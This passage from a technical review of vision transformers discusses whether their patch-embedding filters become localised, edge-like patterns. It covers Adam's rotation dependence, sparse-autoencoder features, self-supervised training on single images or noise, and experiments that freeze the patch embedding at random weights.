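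*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Singh started pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads. The two models in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrix products that determine attention were 56% apart. Singh rotated attention weights, not the patch embedding, but the cause is not specific to attention. Adam squares each gradient entry separately, and squaring does not commute with rotation. The only exceptions are reordering the units and flipping their signs, which do not affect Adam.

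Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested a ViT directly by rotating the gradients before Adam computed its step, then rotating the step back. With random rotations across all the weights, a small ViT trained 96% slower on ImageNet, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, was hardly affected. Rotating only among the weights that feed one output unit did not significantly harm training, but rotating among the weights that leave one input did. In a patch embedding, the first kind of rotation mixes the pixel weights within a filter, and the second mixes filters with each other, as Q does.

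These experiments make it plausible that Adam determines the filters of a ViT, but they do not show that it favours localised ones, because Maes and colleagues measured the training speed of the whole network, not the shape of its filters. To test this, one could train the same ViT once with Adam and once with the variant Singh calls scalar-Adam, which uses a single adaptive step size for all weights, so rotating the weight space does not change how it trains the model. If Adam favours localised filters, those trained with Adam should have a higher inverse participation ratio, though the energy profiles of the two models could still be similar.

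Recent measurements mostly do not show what individual patch embedding filters look like. *What kills v-prediction?* (2026) studies transformers that generate images by removing noise from pixels. It measures how many directions their patch embeddings effectively use, and how strongly the embeddings respond to a fixed set of 280 principal components of the patches. Both quantities depend only on WᵀW, so neither can distinguish a localised filter from a wave. *IRIS* (2026) measures how selectively units inside a ViT respond to the orientation of a pattern. Because the choice of units may be arbitrary, it repeats the measurement for three ways of reading the vectors. But these vectors come from the transformer blocks, after the patch embedding.

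### Edge and curve features beyond the patch embedding

A sparse autoencoder is a way around the arbitrary choice of units. It is a small network that rebuilds a model's internal vectors from a few learned patterns at a time, much as sparse coding rebuilds image patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a version called TopK:

$$h=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}h+b$$

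Here v is the vector for one patch at some layer, and b is a learned offset. W_enc computes many candidate strengths, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. W_dec adds up the corresponding patterns to give the reconstruction, and training makes the reconstruction as close to v as possible. Each entry of h is called a feature. If someone rotated the model's units, an autoencoder with suitably rotated matrices would find the same features.

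The study covers a supervised ViT-B/16, the self-supervised DINOv2 ViT-B/14, and CLIP ViT-B/16, which learned to match images with captions. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer in each model, 6,600 in all, by looking at the patches that activated them most. In all three models, features for lines and colours were common in early layers and features for objects were common in later ones. One layer-0 feature of the supervised ViT responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the patch grid. The researchers also tested some features on artificial images of curves at different angles. In the supervised ViT's second layer, each curve feature responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle. The researchers traced one later curve feature backwards and found that colour contrasts fed a line feature, which fed a simpler curve feature.

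These features are not patch-embedding filters. The autoencoders take as input the residual stream, a running vector for each patch that every layer adds its output to, and each feature combines many units. The curve features form even deeper in the network, from lines that earlier layers detected.

The images and the autoencoder alone could also produce some of the early features. The patch embedding is linear, and in ViT-B/16 it has as many outputs as inputs, so it can preserve all the information in a patch. Training an autoencoder on activations from a nearby layer is therefore similar to sparse coding on photographs, which produces small oriented patterns without a ViT. Training autoencoders on an untrained ViT as well would show how many of the line features come from the images alone.

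Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, compared how well a linear classifier could detect whether a patch contained an object boundary in a trained ViT-B/16 and an untrained one. On the patch embeddings, average precision was 0.456 for the trained model and 0.392 for the untrained one. Chance is about 0.34, the share of test patches with a boundary. By layer 3 the scores were 0.817 and 0.597. The trained model's low score at the embedding is no evidence against edge filters. A linear filter that gives +1 for an edge from light to dark gives −1 for the same edge from dark to light, and no weighted sum of such responses is high for both. Detecting both kinds of edge takes a nonlinearity, which a ViT has only after its patch embedding.

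## Filters in models trained without labels, and whether a model needs them

The filters a network learns seem to depend on its training task as well as on image statistics. Torralba and Weiss found that, in small contrastive networks, stronger alterations to the images made the filters more localised. There is similar evidence from larger models, though most of it again comes from pictures judged by eye.

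### Convolutional networks trained on one image

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, trained AlexNet with three self-supervised methods:

- BiGAN trains one network to generate realistic images from random numbers and another to work back from an image to the numbers. The second network is the one they studied.
- RotNet turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict which.
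- DeepCluster sorts the images into groups by the network's current outputs, trains the network to predict each image's group, and then sorts them again.

These methods normally use the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. Asano and colleagues replaced them with 1.28 million crops of a single picture, in most cases a photograph of 2,560 × 1,920 pixels. They rotated, mirrored and recoloured the crops, which could be as small as a thousandth of the picture. To test each layer, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on that layer's outputs to recognise the ImageNet categories. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

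| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Labels, ImageNet | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| BiGAN, ImageNet | 17.7 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 28.0 |
| BiGAN, one photograph | 20.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| RotNet, ImageNet | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| RotNet, one photograph | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
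| DeepCluster, ImageNet | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |

In the first layer, one photograph did slightly better than all of ImageNet with every method. By the fifth layer it was 10 to 15 points behind. (The first three rows come from an earlier paper with a slightly different test, so small differences from those rows mean little.)

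The image-statistics view would predict this. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers only 11 × 11 pixels, and a photograph of this size has almost five million positions for such a window. But the alterations mattered too. In a smaller experiment, Asano and colleagues trained a generative network on a drawing and tested its first layer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 57.8% with random weights and 57.9% after training on identical copies of the drawing, but 67.9% when they varied the scale of the crops.

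They also published all 96 first-layer filters for each method and picture, and saw "Gabor-like edge detectors and various color blobs", much like the filters of networks trained with labels. They did not fit Gabor functions to the filters. The figure includes only filters learned from single pictures, so it doesn't show whether the same methods would learn different filters from a million photographs.

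The figure suggests that the task matters. BiGAN learned many edge detectors, while DeepCluster seemed to learn many small spots, some of them redundant. The methods also used different crop sizes and nonlinearities, so the task may not be the only cause. Yet the first layers of the two models were about equally useful, at 20.4% and 20.7%, so how the filters look is a poor guide to how well they work.

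Asano and colleagues still concluded that a network needs some edge detectors, because RotNet and DeepCluster learned blurrier filters from the drawing and were less accurate. The support for this is weak, since DeepCluster's first layer scored 19.7% with the drawing, only one point below its score with the photograph and above its score with ImageNet.

### Contrastive training on noise

In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained networks contrastively on several kinds of artificial image. One kind is random noise with roughly the same balance of low and high frequencies as photographs, which is close to the edge-free images that would make a better test than fractals. Another kind, called dead leaves, consists of overlapping, sharp-edged shapes of random size and colour.

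They trained a version of AlexNet on 105,000 images of each kind and then tested a linear classifier on 100 ImageNet categories.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 21% |
| Noise with the frequencies of photographs | 31% |
| The same, with more natural colours | 37% |
| The same, with colours and non-Gaussian structure | 40% |
| Dead leaves of several shapes | 39% |
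| ImageNet photographs | 60% |

Adding colour to the plain noise raised the score by six points, and adding non-Gaussian structure raised it by another three. Dead leaves images scored eight points higher than plain noise, but they differ from it in colour as well as edges, so the gain can't be attributed to edges alone.

Baradad and colleagues published pictures of the patterns that most excite the third and fifth layers of these networks, but no first-layer filters. The training images affected these patterns. After training on dead leaves made only of upright squares, the network responded only to patterns aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes. The first layer may have become equally selective, but we can't tell from accuracy or deeper features. The noise-trained filters that Torralba and Weiss examined were plain waves.

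### DINOv2 and DeiT III

Among ViTs, the most direct comparison is between DINOv2 and DeiT III. In DINOv2, which is self-supervised, a ViT learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. The copy sees other crops of the same image or patches hidden from the first network. DeiT III trains ViTs with labels. Nordström and colleagues plotted principal components for ViTs with a built-in symmetry, and DINOv2 seemed to give more high-frequency patterns and DeiT III clearer ones. They report a similar difference between ordinary ViTs trained in the two ways, but only in a single sentence.

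This symmetry restricts the form of the filters. Nordström and colleagues designed their models so that turning a picture by 90 degrees or mirroring it changes the internal vectors in a fixed, known way. For this to work, every filter has to belong to one of six groups:

- In one group, the filter looks the same after any quarter turn or reflection. DeiT III's components in this group had a round pattern.
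- In three groups, the filter may also change sign under some of these operations.
- In the last two groups, which work as a pair, half a turn reverses the sign of the filter.

A filter with stripes at one angle can't belong to any of the first four groups, because a quarter turn changes the direction of the stripes. The last two groups allow a single direction, but the pattern on one side of the patch must reappear on the opposite side with its sign reversed. So none of these filters can be a Gabor-like pattern confined to one corner, whatever the training task. The model can still detect such patterns by adding filters from different groups. The figure is therefore evidence about which frequencies the two methods favour, but provides little evidence about localisation.

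Rotating the filters into one another leaves their principal components unchanged, so the difference is not just an arbitrary choice of units. It is less clear whether the labels cause the difference. Nordström and colleagues trained the models in the figure on the same photographs, from ImageNet-1k. They also trained ordinary DINOv2 models on ImageNet-1k, but did not specify which ordinary models they meant when they compared the filters. This matters because the public DINOv2 models were trained on a much larger collection of images.

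The recipes differ in more than the use of labels. DeiT III ran for 400 passes through ImageNet-1k with the optimiser LAMB. DINOv2 ran for 125,000 steps of 1,024 images, or about 100 passes, with AdamW, a variant of Adam. DeiT III blends pairs of pictures and pastes pieces of one into another, while DINOv2 relies on different crops of the same picture. Any of these differences could affect the filters. In Chowers and Weiss's formula, longer training strengthens the high frequencies, but DINOv2 had more of them despite its shorter training, so the length of training is not an obvious explanation. However, the formula does not cover optimisers such as LAMB and AdamW.

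### Freezing the filters at random values

Even if training reliably produces certain filters, the model may not need them. For convolutional networks the evidence is mixed. Freezing the first layer of deep VGG networks at random values made almost no difference to accuracy, as Chowers and Weiss found. Asano and colleagues froze the first two layers of AlexNet, trained the rest on ImageNet with labels, and got a large effect:

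| First two layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned with labels, not frozen | 59.4% |
| Random | 42.6% |
| Fixed, hand-designed Gabor-like filters | 49.2% |
| Learned by DeepCluster from one photograph | 52.5% |

Hand-designed filters beat random ones by 6.6 points, so structure in the early layers clearly helped AlexNet. The size of the first layer may explain part of the contrast with VGG. AlexNet's first layer has only 96 outputs for a window of 363 values, so it can't keep all the information, while VGG11's can. AlexNet also had a second random layer, which could have caused much of the loss in performance.

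The best-known experiment on ViTs is in Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, which introduced a contrastive method called MoCo v3. For each image, the ViT turns one crop into a vector q, and a slowly updated copy of the ViT turns another crop into a vector k⁺. The vectors k⁻ come from other images. Training minimises

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k^-}e^{(q\cdot k^-\,-\,q\cdot k^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

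The loss is small when q is much closer to k⁺ than to any k⁻. The constant τ, here 0.2, controls how strongly small differences in closeness affect the loss.

Chen and colleagues noticed that accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly during training and then recovered. The drops coincided with spikes in the gradients, which the optimiser uses to update the weights. The spikes appeared first in the patch embedding and reached the last layers tens of steps later. So they left the patch embedding at its random starting weights and trained only the rest of the model. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16 after 100 passes through ImageNet, again measured with a linear classifier on the frozen model.

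| Base learning rate | Learned patch embedding | Frozen random patch embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| 0.0001 | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| 0.00015 | 71.7% | 73.4% |

The largest gain, 1.7 points, came at the highest learning rate, where training with a learned patch embedding was least stable. This gain somewhat overstates the advantage, because the learned embedding did better with other settings. Its best result, 72.6% with batches half the size, leaves a gap of 0.8 points, which is still more than the 0.1 to 0.3 points by which repeated runs usually differed.

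Freezing also improved accuracy with three other self-supervised methods. It added 0.8 points with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and 1.3 points with BYOL, which does not compare different images. With SwAV, a clustering method, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 66.4% because the frozen layer allowed a higher learning rate before training broke down.

They explain that the model can do without learned filters because its patch embedding layer is complete. In ViT-B/16, this layer has as many outputs as inputs, so a random matrix almost certainly has an inverse and loses no information.

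It also matters that a ViT has no nonlinearity on individual units straight after the patch embedding. Let W be the random filters and A the first learned matrix that reads their outputs. Leaving aside the position vector and the normalisation, the model computes

$$A(Wx)=(AW)x$$

so the rows of AW act as filters on the patch. If W has an inverse and the model would benefit from a set of filters F, training can produce them by setting A = FW⁻¹. The experiment therefore shows that the patch embedding itself need not contain Gabor-like filters. The model may still learn such filters one matrix later, and one could check by drawing the rows of AW.

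The gain in accuracy also doesn't show that random filters are better than learned ones, because a model that learns its patch embedding could in principle arrive at the same random weights. Freezing only restricts which weights the model can reach. Chen and colleagues concluded that the underlying problem is the optimisation. They thought the first layer was unlikely to be the root cause, and training could still become unstable at high learning rates after they froze it. Normalising the layer's outputs or weights did not help. Limiting the size of its gradients helped only when the limit was so tight that the layer was nearly frozen.

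### When the patch embedding has fewer outputs than inputs

The argument from completeness doesn't apply to smaller models. With 16-pixel patches, ViT-Tiny must reduce the 768 values in each patch to 192 outputs, so it loses three quarters of the directions in which a patch can vary. In *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-Tiny with MoCo v3 and got better results with a learned patch embedding, though they did not publish the size of the difference.

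Training can't change which directions random filters keep, so every row of AW is a mixture of 192 random patterns. The closest such mixture to a typical Gabor-like filter has a correlation of only about 0.5 with it. This is because a random quarter of the directions contains, on average, a quarter of the filter's squared weight, and the correlation is the square root of that fraction.

Less information is lost than this suggests, because photographs vary mostly along a few directions. Suppose a layer on the four-pixel patches from earlier has one output, so that it also has a quarter as many outputs as inputs. The best filter it could learn is the first principal component, whose output is enough to reconstruct 88% of the variance. A filter with equal squared weight on all four principal components, as a random one has on average, still allows 78%.

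This may be why Chen and colleagues could also use a frozen random patch embedding in ViT-Small, where it maps 768 inputs to 384 outputs. The model reached 72.5% after 300 passes, compared with 76.5% for ViT-B. They did not report a ViT-Small with a learned patch embedding, so the effect of freezing in that model is unknown.

More stable training, rather than compression, may also explain the ViT-Tiny result. Wang and colleagues found that instability was not the main problem in small networks, so freezing had less instability to reduce. They also used batches of 1,024 images, at which Chen and colleagues had seen fairly smooth training even with ViT-B, whereas the gains in the table above are for batches of 4,096. Since both groups scaled the learning rate with the batch size, the same base rate of 0.00015 meant an actual rate of 0.0006 for ViT-Tiny and 0.0024 for ViT-B. Training both models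 at both batch sizes, with and without freezing, could separate the two explanations. If compression is the reason, freezing should hurt ViT-Tiny even where training is unstable enough for ViT-B to benefit.

Freezing the patch embedding has not become a general rule. Wang and colleagues made a learned embedding their default. Nordström and colleagues also trained the embedding in their DINOv2 models, and instead of freezing it, they addressed instability by switching to a number format with a wider range.

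Nordström and colleagues also tested whether constraining the filters helps. In a ViT-B trained with labels, they removed the symmetry requirement from the patch embedding but kept the rest of the symmetric design. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.4%, even though the unconstrained layer could have learned the same symmetric filters. But the later layers of this model are designed for symmetric inputs, so an ordinary ViT might not benefit from the same constraint.
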